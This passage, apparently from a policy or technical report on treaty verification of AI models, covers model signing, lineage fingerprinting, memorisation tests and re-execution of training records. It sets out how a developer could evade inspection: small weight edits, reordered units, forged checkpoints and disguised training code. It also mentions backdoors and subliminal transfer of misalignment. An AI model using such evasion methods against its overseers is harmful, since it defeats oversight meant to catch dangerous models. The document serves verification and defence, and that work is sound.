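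If every routine conversion created an undeclared file, honest laboratories would have plenty of them, and finding one would tell inspectors very little. Laboratories could either declare every converted copy they keep or record exactly how they made it, so that inspectors could repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai's results suggest that the second option works only with careful records. They tried to recreate eight published files from four models using the models' public description pages, and succeeded with one. After they added the build setting and the exact format of each table, they could recreate seven on one type of computer. They also had to use the publisher's calibration file, a set of statistics that guides the rounding, because the one they recomputed from the same text didn't match.

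Accepting a near match would be simpler but dangerous. Liu and Tsai found that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights, spread evenly, without the changes being distinguishable from ordinary rounding differences. Their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted edit to one part of the model. Inspectors should therefore insist on an exact match and treat any other file as one they still have to identify.

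### Model signing today

AI companies have begun to publish signed hashes of their models. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from a manifest of these hashes. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. In this format, one signature covers the hashes of weights, settings and even datasets, and the publisher stores the signature in a separate file.

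Some publishers now sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, automatically signed models as people uploaded them. Fewer users check the signatures. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that operators still had to set up checks by hand for the models their servers downloaded, and a proposal to build these checks into KServe, a common system for running models, was still under review.

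Signing a model protects its users against tampering by someone else, but under a treaty the signer is the one who might cheat. A signature would still stop Laboratory A from later denying that it made a declaration, but it would not show the laboratory's intentions. Kliukovkin also points out that an attacker can replace a signed model with an older one whose signature is also valid. The signature on a declaration should therefore cover the artifact's name, version and date as well as its hash.

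Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a public log of signatures, which helps a company notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name. An inspectorate could keep a similar log, though probably not a public one, since even the number of entries would interest a rival.

### What a treaty would have to add

The parties would first need to agree on a file format. Safetensors is a good candidate, because opening one can't run hidden code, and inspectors will be opening files from laboratories they don't trust. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, has handed the format to the PyTorch Foundation, according to IT-Administrator's *Tech-Riesen gründen Bündnis für KI-Sicherheit*. The treaty would also have to fix the number format, the order of the tables and the size of the pieces in the Merkle tree, because 32 MB pieces would give a different root from 64 MB ones.

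A declaration scheme could require laboratories to sort the hidden units in each layer, say by their first weight. This would undo any shuffling, so honest laboratories would have fewer accidental hash mismatches. It wouldn't stop a dishonest laboratory from sorting the units as required and then flipping one bit to change the hash.

The parties would also have to trust the hash function. The United States standardised SHA-256, and a rival might suspect that American cryptographers know of a weakness in it. Perry and Zhukov's warhead scheme deals with this by using two functions, SHA-256 and a Russian standard called GOST, and writing one result after the other:

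H(x) = SHA-256(x) ‖ GOST(x)

A cheat would need two files that have the same hash under both functions, so each country only has to trust its own function. A US–Chinese agreement could pair SHA-256 with China's SM3 standard, which also produces 256-bit hashes. The combined hash would be 64 bytes long, and the proof for one piece of the specimen would grow from 384 to 768 bytes.

Writing the results of two hash functions side by side protects against forgery but not against leaks. If one function turned out to be reversible, a rival could use that function's half of the hash to work out a short entry, such as the name of a site, even if the other function were sound. Philippe and colleagues mention more elaborate combinations that keep each needed property as long as one of the functions has it.

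They also suggest recomputing commitments with new functions if doubts arise about the old ones. Laboratories could do the same for their models, but only while they still have the weights. Once Laboratory A deletes the specimen in June 2027, nobody can hash it again. The old hash would probably remain safe for some time, since a method for finding collisions doesn't usually let anyone create a file that matches an existing hash. The inspectorate should still replace a weakening function before the retention dates pass.

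## Can inspectors tell which model an artifact was derived from?

Laboratory A's declaration names a public 70-billion-parameter model as the specimen's base. Hashes can't show whether one model was derived from another, but fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their old values, and researchers have built several tests for this resemblance in the weights or in the model's answers. The tests work well on public models when one model inherited another's weights, but badly when it only learned from the other's outputs.

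### Why the base model matters

A laboratory could have a reason to lie about an artifact's base model, because the base indicates how capable the artifact is and may determine whether the laboratory has to declare it. If the laboratory had fine-tuned its own best model, it could make the result look much less capable by naming a weaker public model of the same shape.

Lineage also links the variants of one model. If inspectors discover a dangerous flaw in a base model, they will want to find every model derived from it. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give this as a reason for testing ancestry after an audit. Public records are a poor substitute for testing because they are often missing or unverified. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a base model but doesn't require or verify the entry, and Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*,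 cite a survey in which more than 60% of the site's models listed no parent.

A shared base may also help predict hidden traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model with the same base on the filtered sequences. The student came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher could also make a student misaligned.

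The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This is probably because the teacher's trait is a small change to weights the student also started with, so imitating the teacher on any subject pushes the student's weights in a similar direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. An inspector who learns that a laboratory trained one model on the outputs of another with the same base should therefore test both for the same traits, even if the training data looks harmless.

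### Tests that read the weights

The simplest test compares the tables of weights that control attention, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones. For each kind of table, the inspector computes the standard deviation of the weights in each layer, so a 48-layer model gives a list of 48 numbers. The inspector then calculates the correlation between two models' lists, which is close to 1 if the lists rise and fall together.

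This test became well known in July 2025, when an anonymous group used it to argue that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group reported a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim. The group's analysis later went offline, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could repeat the calculation.

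Later measurements make Pangu's 0.927 less convincing. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, computed the same kind of correlation for 27 pairs of models from different developers. Five pairs scored above 0.927, the highest being Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956. Fine-tuned models scored at least 0.997 against their own base models. But heavy further training could lower a real descendant's score, so Pangu's result doesn't clear Huawei either. Per-layer statistics are useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but are a weak basis for an accusation.

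Cosine similarity uses the weights themselves. If a₁, a₂, … are the weights of one model and b₁, b₂, … are the weights in the same positions in another, it is

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

The modelDNA tool estimates how similar two models are, on a scale where identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. It samples about half a million weights for each kind of table. It chooses their positions from the table's role, layer and size, so the positions are the same in any two models of the same shape. A copy of Mistral-7B stored at about four bits per weight scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. One lightly fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.9998 against its base.

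Pruning, which sets some weights to zero to save computation, lowers the cosine only modestly because developers usually remove the smallest weights. If a model's weights follow a bell curve, removing the smaller half eliminates only about 7% of the sum of squares and leaves a cosine of about 0.96.

However, the cosine is reliable only when it compares corresponding positions in the two models, and a laboratory can reorder a model's hidden units without changing what the model does. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) reordered the units in fine-tuned models from four public families. The cosine with the base model fell by more than 93% in every case.

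Singular values avoid this problem. A table of weights stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are those amounts. They stay the same if someone reorders the table's rows or columns. Chen and colleagues combine them into one number for each table:

t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

This test correlates these numbers across layers, as in the first test, and averages the result over seven kinds of table. Fine-tuned models scored at least 0.997 against their base models, and no unrelated pair scored above 0.622. Pairs of different-sized models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored between 0.45 and 0.93.

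t(W) also equals the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. If the weights average about zero, it is proportional to their standard deviation. Chen and colleagues' test therefore closely resembles the per-layer statistics, and its better results probably come from covering more tables and averaging them separately. modelDNA uses more of the information in the singular values by comparing the 32 largest in a sample of layers.

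Centred residual signatures separate models more sharply, and in Thakur and Khoury's test on small language models, each comparison took about 5 milliseconds, against 50 for cosine similarity. Each layer of a language model contains a small network like the one in the previous section, with a table W₁ leading into the hidden units and a table W₂ leading out. Thakur and Khoury multiply the two tables to get M = W₂W₁. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change M, because (W₂Pᵀ)(PW₁) = W₂W₁. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the product is 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13 in either order.

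These products can't show ancestry on their own, because training gives all such models a similar pattern along the diagonal of M. Thakur and Khoury remove it by subtracting the diagonal's average:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal, d is its number of rows, and I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If M has rows (−3, 1) and (2, −1), its diagonal averages −2, so R has rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1). The lineage score is the cosine between the two models' versions of R, averaged over the layers. In small models built like GPT-2, removing the diagonal pattern reduced the average similarity between independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

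Thakur and Khoury also tested the score on public models. Two chat models made from Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 and 0.996 against it. CodeLlama-7B, which Meta made by training Llama-2 much further on computer code, scored 0.336. It was still easy to recognise as related to Llama-2-7B, because seven independently trained models with almost the same design scored no higher than 0.0004.

The table combines results from the three 2026 papers. The scores are on different scales, so the useful comparison is between related and unrelated models within each test.

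| Test | After fine-tuning | After pruning | After quantization | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of per-layer statistics | 0.997 to 1.000 | No score given | No score given | 0.48 to 0.956 |
| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.9998 for one light fine-tune | No score given | 0.998 at about four bits | 0.003 to 0.158 |
| Singular-value energy | 0.997 to 1.000 | 1.000 with 10–30% removed | 1.000 at eight and four bits | 0.03 to 0.62 |
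| Centred residual signature | 0.980 in small models; 0.336 for CodeLlama | 0.855 or more with 30–70% removed | 0.999 at eight and six bits | 0.004 or less |

Chen and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moves a model. They took the 256 directions that each table stretches most, compared them with the corresponding directions in the base model, and averaged the cosines of the three worst-aligned pairs. They repeated this for the three worst layers of each kind of table. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.976 after fine-tuning on 5,200 examples to 0.935 with 13,000, 0.903 with 26,000 and 0.889 with 52,000.

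An inspector could use a score like this to notice that an artifact had changed much more than training on its declared 20,000 conversations would explain. The check would be rough because the amount of change also depends on the training settings. Quantizing a model to four bits without further training lowered the score to 0.357, so the inspector would have to compare files stored at the same precision.

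All these tests need a full set of weights, so inspectors who found only the 0.4 GB adapter would have to load it onto the declared base and see whether the declared behaviour appeared.

### Parents, grandparents and siblings

A high score shows that two models share an ancestor, but it doesn't show which came first. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish parent from child. Two siblings fine-tuned from one base will also score highly against each other.

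This lets a laboratory give a true but incomplete answer. Suppose Laboratory A had started from a hacking model fine-tuned from the public base. If it declared only the public base, the specimen would still pass the test, and inspectors would miss the most worrying step in its history.

A register of declared artifacts would help here, because inspectors could compare a new file with everything already on the list. Bin Adil and Aamir developed a method for merged models, which developers make by averaging the weights of several models, that shows how this might work. It takes samples x₁, x₂, … from the possible parents and looks for the proportions α₁, α₂, … that best reproduce the sample y from the merged model:

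y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

The developer of Monarch-7B had published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three models, and the method recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. For Monarch-7B's descendant AlphaMonarch-7B, the method assigned all the weight to Monarch-7B when that model was among the candidates. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, it spread the weight among them and gave one grandparent 44%. The method can therefore identify a parent only if it is on the list of candidates, and an undeclared parent won't be.

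Changes to a model's structure can also hide its origin, even when the developer isn't trying to conceal it. Developers built SOLAR-10.7B by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. modelDNA reported the difference in layers but returned no match, because it can't yet line up models of different depths. Laboratories would have to declare such changes so that inspectors know which layers to compare.

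Identifying a descendant's parent does not show whether the descendant is hazardous. modelDNA identified the right parent for the lightly fine-tuned Llama-2 model but labelled it a quantized copy, because the fine-tuning had changed so little. It could make the same mistake with the specimen, labelling it an ordinary quantized copy of the public model even though it sabotages code.

### Tests that need only the model's answers

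A laboratory might let inspectors send prompts to a model and see its replies, but not read its weights. Nikolić and colleagues designed a test for this situation. They send the same random prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, and count how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so the researchers also compare the suspect with a set of control models. The possible parent has to agree with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

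In an invented example, inspectors send the specimen 1,000 prompts. It agrees with its declared base on 620 and with the closest control on 480. To judge the gap, they divide it by the variation they would expect from chance:

z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1000) ≈ 6.3

The 0.55 is the average of the two agreement rates, and 0.45 is 1 minus that average. A z of 6.3 is far larger than chance would normally produce. If the specimen agreed with the declared base on only 500 prompts, z would be about 0.9 and the test would be inconclusive. Nikolić and colleagues also adjust the threshold for the number of controls, because more comparisons make a high z more likely to occur by chance.

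The method was tested on over 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. Of the relationships it reported, 90–95% were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real relationships (recall). These are good results for a test that uses one token per prompt. Most errors should come from the choice of controls and from how much the developer changed the model. Two medical models trained on similar data may agree often without being related, while heavy fine-tuning can make a child model unlike its parent.

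*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the 20 tokens each model ranks highest as the next one, not just the first choice, for 250 fixed prompts such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". For each prompt, it divides the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists, then averages the results. Two lists of five tokens with three in common would score 3/7, or 0.43.

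The main results use a layer near the end of the model, which requires access to its internals, but the method worked slightly better on the final output. A pair of models from the same lineage group has a higher output score than a pair from different groups about 90% of the time, or 87% with only the top five tokens. Quantization had a limited effect. A model stored with eight bits per weight scored 0.92 against its original, and models with four bits scored 0.82 to 0.85.

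The method identifies a model's family more reliably than its exact base model. Wu and colleagues tested it on five models that DeepSeek had derived from known bases, ranking 33 candidates for each. The true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four, behind a relative such as its instruction-tuned version.

Models trained on the same data can also look related. Fine-tuned models scored an average of 0.39 for output similarity to their base models, while Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights, scored 0.48 against each other. The similarity persisted when another organisation trained a model of a different design on the same text. If two laboratories train on much the same parts of the internet, a high output score could lead inspectors to wrongly suspect copying.

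### Distillation

A distilled model inherits no weights from its teacher. Thakur and Khoury trained small student models from scratch on their teachers' outputs. The students' average lineage score against their teachers was 0.002, about the same as the 0.003 for independently trained models, so inspectors could not have detected the distillation from the weights alone.

The term "distilled" can make the tests look better than they are. Chen and colleagues report a score of 0.999 for a "distilled" model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the outputs of its own R1 model. The score compares the student with the Qwen model that supplied its starting weights, not with R1, the teacher that supplied the new behaviour.

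A declaration should therefore have separate entries for the model that supplied the weights and for any models that wrote the training data. Inspectors can check the first entry with weight tests, but they would have to check the second mainly by examining the training data or re-running the training.

Output tests did not clearly distinguish DeepSeek-V3's students as a group from other models when Wu and colleagues tried them, even though a distilled student is supposed to imitate its teacher's answers. They sampled DeepSeek-V3's answers through a public interface and compared them with those of 13 smaller models, including several of its students. Two of the students chose the same first token as DeepSeek-V3 on 85% of prompts, but Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which was not a student, did so on 86%. A gap between students and other models as large as the one observed would arise by chance about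 13% of the time.

Holding the base model constant gave a clearer sign. A student made from Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for Llama-3.1-8B itself. An inspector who knows the student's base could look for this kind of shift. One pair is little evidence, though, and other training could shift a model in the same direction.

The gap is slightly less serious for subliminal learning, which works mainly when the teacher and student share a base model. Weight tests can detect a shared base, though they can't show which model taught the other. They don't help when a student with fresh weights learns a dangerous skill openly from a teacher's worked examples.

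### How many alarms would be false?

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if few laboratories lie. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 declared lineages, of which 20 are false. Their test catches 85% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the same for any test:

- False claims flagged: 20 × 0.85 = 17
- True claims flagged: 980 × 0.05 = 49

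Only 17 of the 66 alarms, about 26%, are for false declarations, and three false declarations raise no alarm. An inspectorate that treated every alarm as a violation would wrongly accuse laboratories almost three times as often as it caught a false declaration.

A second test on the 66 flagged claims would help. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 14 of the 17 false claims and only two or three of the 49 true ones. But the two tests' mistakes are probably related. A model with as much further training as CodeLlama may have drifted from its base in both its weights and its answers, so two different tests could fail for the same reason.

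The 5% error rate may also be too low. Nikolić and colleagues' test missed 10–20% of real relationships. If inspectors flagged every declared base model that the test failed to confirm, they would wrongly flag 98 to 196 of the 980 true claims.

Bin Adil and Aamir got better results, but from a small sample. Their tool, modelDNA, ranked the correct parent first for all 13 models in its main test and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. A tool that succeeded only 79% of the time would still get all 13 right in about one in twenty such tests. They make the same point and interpret the result as no errors at this scale.

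modelDNA is also designed for a different kind of dispute, in which the worst mistake is to accuse an honest developer of copying, so it reports a match only when the evidence is strong. Under a treaty, a low score would usually be the basis for accusing a laboratory of lying when it says that its artifact came from a certain base. A strict threshold for matches would then lead to more false accusations. Inspectors would need two thresholds, one for confirming a claim and a much lower one for challenging it, and would investigate further when a score fell between them.

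Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that developers can deliberately alter a model to weaken its fingerprints.

### When the base model is secret

Most of the evidence comes from public models much smaller than the specimen. Thakur and Khoury's largest model had about 8 billion parameters, and the largest in Wu and colleagues' main set had 32 billion. The arithmetic behind the weight tests doesn't depend on size, so the tests may well work on larger models. Access to weights is a harder problem, because laboratories usually keep their best models secret and inspectors can't compare an artifact with weights they don't have.

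Inspectors might not need the weights. modelDNA stores a fingerprint of about 1.5 MB for each model, and its library of 37 base models takes up 57 MB. A laboratory could compute such a fingerprint for each secret base model and give it to the inspectorate. Inspectors would want to watch the computation and check the hash of the model file, because the laboratory could otherwise submit a fingerprint of some other model. If the laboratory refused to hand over the fingerprint, it could run the comparison on its own machine under supervision and release only the score.

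Inspectors would also need to know what score to expect from unrelated models. For Llama-2-7B, Thakur and Khoury could use seven independently trained models because other developers had adopted almost the same design. With n unrelated models, their statistical method can't give a false-match probability below 1/(n + 1), so with seven the lowest it can give is 1 in 8, however wide the gap in scores. A secret model with an unusual design might have no independent models of the same shape, and a laboratory would be unlikely to train a second frontier model just to calibrate a test.

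Theory can fill part of the gap. If the tables R in two unrelated models were completely random, their average cosine would typically be about 1/(d√L), where d is the number of rows and L is the number of layers. For Llama-2-7B, with 4,096 rows and 32 layers, this is about 0.00004. Six of the seven unrelated models scored close to this or lower, but OpenLLaMA-7B scored 0.0004, about nine times as much, so independently trained models are evidently not quite random relative to each other. For a secret design, inspectors could safely treat 0.9 as a match and 0.0001 as no match, but they would have little basis for judging a score of 0.01.

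The difficulty depends on what the laboratory claims. If it names a public base, as Laboratory A does, inspectors can download that model and test the claim without seeing any secret weights. A score near zero would be strong evidence against the declaration, unless the laboratory could explain it by a change of structure or very heavy retraining. If the laboratory names a secret base, inspectors need its cooperation to compare the two. If it says it trained the artifact from scratch, inspectors can compare the file with every fingerprint they hold, but finding no match would not prove the claim, because the real parent could be a model that the laboratory never declared.

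## Can the declared training data be checked?

Laboratory A's declaration includes the hash of a dataset of 20,000 conversations. A matching hash shows that the laboratory has the file, but not that it used the file to train the specimen. Inspectors would have to check that the laboratory used these conversations, that it used no other data, and that the model it names wrote them.

The hardest claim to check is that the model was trained only on the declared data. Inspectors can test a model for signs that it was trained on a particular conversation, but only if they have the conversation. To detect undeclared data, they usually have to repeat some or all of the training and see whether the declared data alone produce the declared weights.

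### Were the declared data used?

Models tend to predict text they have trained on better than similar text they haven't. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned this into a test. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and they define a model's memorisation of an item d as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-back text − loss on d

where W is the model's weights. In an invented example, the specimen has a loss of 1.9 on conversations that Laboratory A held back and 1.6 on a declared one, so M is 0.3. If M was already 0.3 in the base model, the conversation is just easy to predict. If it was close to zero, the specimen probably trained on it.

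Choi and her co-authors trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorisation of each stretch of data peaked at the next checkpoint and then faded. They could see this pattern from 1% of the data. Their new tests would need about 1.3% as much computation as the training run, and could also detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used in a stretch of training.

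The memorisation tests failed to detect extra data. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of training, memorisation of the declared text looked normal. Memorisation also seems to weaken near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

### Repeating part of the training

Re-execution can reveal extra data without anyone knowing what they are. It would work like this:

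1. The laboratory saves checkpoints during training, along with the state of the optimizer, the routine that decides how to adjust the weights. It hashes them with the training code, the settings and the order of the data, and sends the inspectorate the Merkle root.
2. The inspectorate then picks segments at random. A segment is the training between one checkpoint and the next.
3. For each segment, the laboratory produces the starting checkpoint, the data and the final checkpoint, and proves that they belong to the committed set.
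4. Inspectors load the starting checkpoint, run the training code on the data, and compare their weights with the laboratory's.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the difference as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the starting weights, w′ is the laboratory's final weights, and ŵ is the inspectors' result. The double bars mean distance. Suppose a model has only two weights, which start at (1.00, 2.00). The inspectors reach (1.03, 2.04), which is 0.05 from the start, while the laboratory declared (1.03, 2.041). The two results are 0.001 apart, so e is 0.02. The segment passes if e is below an agreed tolerance.

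If a share f of the segments is false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − f. All k checks miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 5% and k = 59, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 59 would also be enough for a run of a million segments.

The specimen's training had 305 steps. If each step is a segment, inspectors could repeat 59 of them in about four minutes. If the laboratory falsified 15 steps, the chance of catching at least one is about 96%, slightly higher than the formula gives because inspectors never pick the same step twice. If it falsified only one, the chance falls to 59/305, or 19%. One step holds about 66 conversations, which may be enough to do harm. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues warn in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that a few data points can give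 a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on forged training records for three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The forger trained honestly for a while, then copied the last real checkpoint to fill the rest of the record. Under the formula, at most 35% of records missing a tenth of the training should pass ten checks. The share that passed ranged from 31% to 49% across the networks, mostly because of luck in the draw. When half the training was missing, none passed. The checks had to repeat the computation to work. Detectors that used only the statistics reported during training did little better than chance at telling forged runs from honest ones.

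If the inspectorate reveals which segments it has drawn while training continues, the laboratory will know when the checks have run out and can falsify everything after that. Each segment must end where the next one starts, and the last must end at the declared model. Otherwise the laboratory could offer segments from an honest run and declare a different model.

### How a false record could pass

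Re-execution grew out of a method for settling who owns a model. The original proposal, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), has developers keep a training log that someone who stole the finished weights would struggle to reproduce. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) explains that this works only if forging a log takes more effort than making a real one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers soon found forgeries that took less effort. Choi and colleagues describe two, in which a forger either chooses supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the final ones or designs training examples that push the weights towards a chosen target.

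A treaty needs stronger protection than this, because a cheating laboratory would willingly use more computation to forge a record than it used for the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that monitoring a laboratory's total chip use could limit the computation available for forgery. That would help with very large runs, but Laboratory A could use a hundred times the specimen's training computation on a forgery by running one server for 37 hours.

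Choi and colleagues therefore ask for two properties. A record is faithful if training on the declared data really does produce the declared checkpoints. It is unique if the developer could not have found another dataset that would produce them too. To make records unique, they use the data to set the random seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ‖ means writing one value after another. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If Laboratory A changed one word of one conversation, the order of all 20,000 conversations would change. The laboratory therefore couldn't arrange them in a helpful order, or tailor a conversation to the weights the model would have on reaching it.

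The two kinds of test work best together. Adding data to one segment makes the weights move unusually far, so inspectors can see which segment to repeat. A laboratory could hide the jump by removing some declared data to make room, but the memorisation test should then detect that the declared data is missing. Choi and colleagues admit that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could still go undetected.

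Hidden training could also come before the record begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains on a private dataset first and an approved one afterwards. Laboratory A would be doing this if it built the specimen on an undeclared hacking model. The weight tests in the previous section could miss this, but re-execution can catch it if inspectors start from the public base model, whose hash they know, and an adapter that doesn't yet change anything, as engineers normally do. If the specimen came from the hacking model, the inspectors' weights would differ from the specimen's.

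The laboratory might also cheat in the code. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that copies finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors who ran it would get a perfect match and learn nothing about how the laboratory made the model. They could prevent this by requiring the code to follow the usual form of training:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ), where gᵢ = ∇L(Wᵢ; Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the data for step i, and the gradient gᵢ measures how small changes to the weights would affect the loss L. The update rule u takes only the gradients as input, and Baker and colleagues would keep it too short to hide a model in. Inspectors can calculate the gradients with their own program. For ordinary fine-tuning, it would be simpler for the inspectorate to supply the whole training program and let laboratories choose the settings.

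### Why honest runs give different weights

As with quantization, rounding can make two honest runs on the same data end with slightly different weights. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common two-byte format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, then 1, gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't store, so it rounds to −65,504 and the total is 0. Different chips add in different orders. For one sum of four products, an Nvidia L40S gave 0 and an Nvidia A100 gave 0.0020. Such differences can build up over a training run.

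The tolerance has to be larger than these differences but much smaller than the effect of training on other data. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs at ten times the largest error in their own honest re-runs, which gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84 for their image classifiers. A tolerance of 0.84 is close to useless, since a forger who does no training in a segment scores 1. One forged record passed because inspectors drew only one suspicious segment, and 35 of its 50 steps were genuine. The segment scored 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65.

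Even a tighter tolerance leaves some room for cheating. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a forger can replace some data points while keeping the weight updates almost identical. Removing the differences would be better, because inspectors could then demand an exact match.

The easiest way is to use the same equipment. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for checking model outputs, reports that Nvidia's standard matrix routines give repeatable results on identical H100-family chips running the same software version. The system therefore uses one chip design throughout. Inspectors could do the same, as long as the laboratory recorded its chip type and software versions and used settings that make the rest of training repeatable.

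Software can also fix the order of every operation. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that does this, and Donaghy and colleagues used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Their software lets anyone repeat a single step of the model's original training on Nvidia chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors and get exactly the same bits. Fixing the order slows the computation somewhat, and the laboratory must use the library from the start of training.

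Badash and colleagues' method requires no changes to the laboratory's software. Their program imitates an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, and it matched every result in their tests on three generations of chips. Inspectors who distrusted the laboratory's chips could use it, but only on small samples. At a trillion operations a second, repeating one step of the specimen's training would take nearly four hours and the whole run seven weeks, not counting the extra work of imitating the chip.

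### Repeating a small run in full

Inspectors can't fully repeat the training of a leading model. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined. The specimen's fine-tuning takes 22 minutes on one server, so inspectors could repeat all of it.

Repeating the training run on the declared data with the same chips, software and settings should produce an adapter with exactly the declared hash. This check needs no tolerance or intermediate checkpoints, and training on even one undeclared conversation would almost certainly change the hash. For a small run, a matching hash is the best evidence available that the laboratory used nothing else. Checking only a sample may not save compute. Nguyen and colleagues' checks used 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model once, mostly because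 they needed a full reference run.

One server could repeat about 65 runs of this size a day, so computing power would not be the main constraint. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) similarly proposes that independent bodies retrain small open-source models and publish hashes of the results.

Record-keeping is a bigger problem. Many existing research models were probably trained without saving the random seeds or exact software versions, so an agreement would need a separate rule for them. Inspectors could still run memorisation tests on these models, or repeat the training and see whether the result behaves similarly, but either would be weaker evidence.

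Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is also harder to repeat. The model produces much of its own training data, so nobody can fix the data's order in advance. To repeat a run like OpenAI's biology training of gpt-oss, inspectors would need a copy of every web page the model retrieved, because some of the pages will have changed.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

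A laboratory could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince inspectors that it did a calculation correctly without showing them the numbers. In principle, it could prove that its training program produced the declared adapter from the declared base model and dataset. Inspectors would see only short commitments to the weights and data. The proof would cover every training step, whereas sampling checks only some of them.

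Proving how a large model was trained would take an enormous amount of computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including Kaizen, which needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image network with 10.1 million weights. The specimen's base model is about 7,000 times larger. If the time grew in proportion, one step would take 71 days and all 305 would take 59 years. This is a crude estimate, since the networks differ and many machines could share the work.

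Proofs designed for fine-tuning may reduce it. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a proof system for training the kind of adapter Laboratory A used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about which data a developer may use, and its proof fails if the developer swaps in a forbidden example or skips an update. Such a proof would show inspectors that the laboratory had trained on the committed file and followed the rules, but they still couldn't read the dataset, so they would miss any danger that the rules didn't cover.

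Liang and colleagues' method tests the finished model instead of proving how it was trained. The laboratory commits to the weights, the inspectorate chooses some text, and the laboratory proves the model's loss on it. By adding up separate measurements of the main operations, they estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second. An unusually low loss on a declared conversation would suggest that the model was trained on it, so inspectors could run a kind of memorisation test without seeing the weights. But they would need a copy of the conversation, and the proof wouldn't show what else the model had learned from.

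### Where did the data come from?

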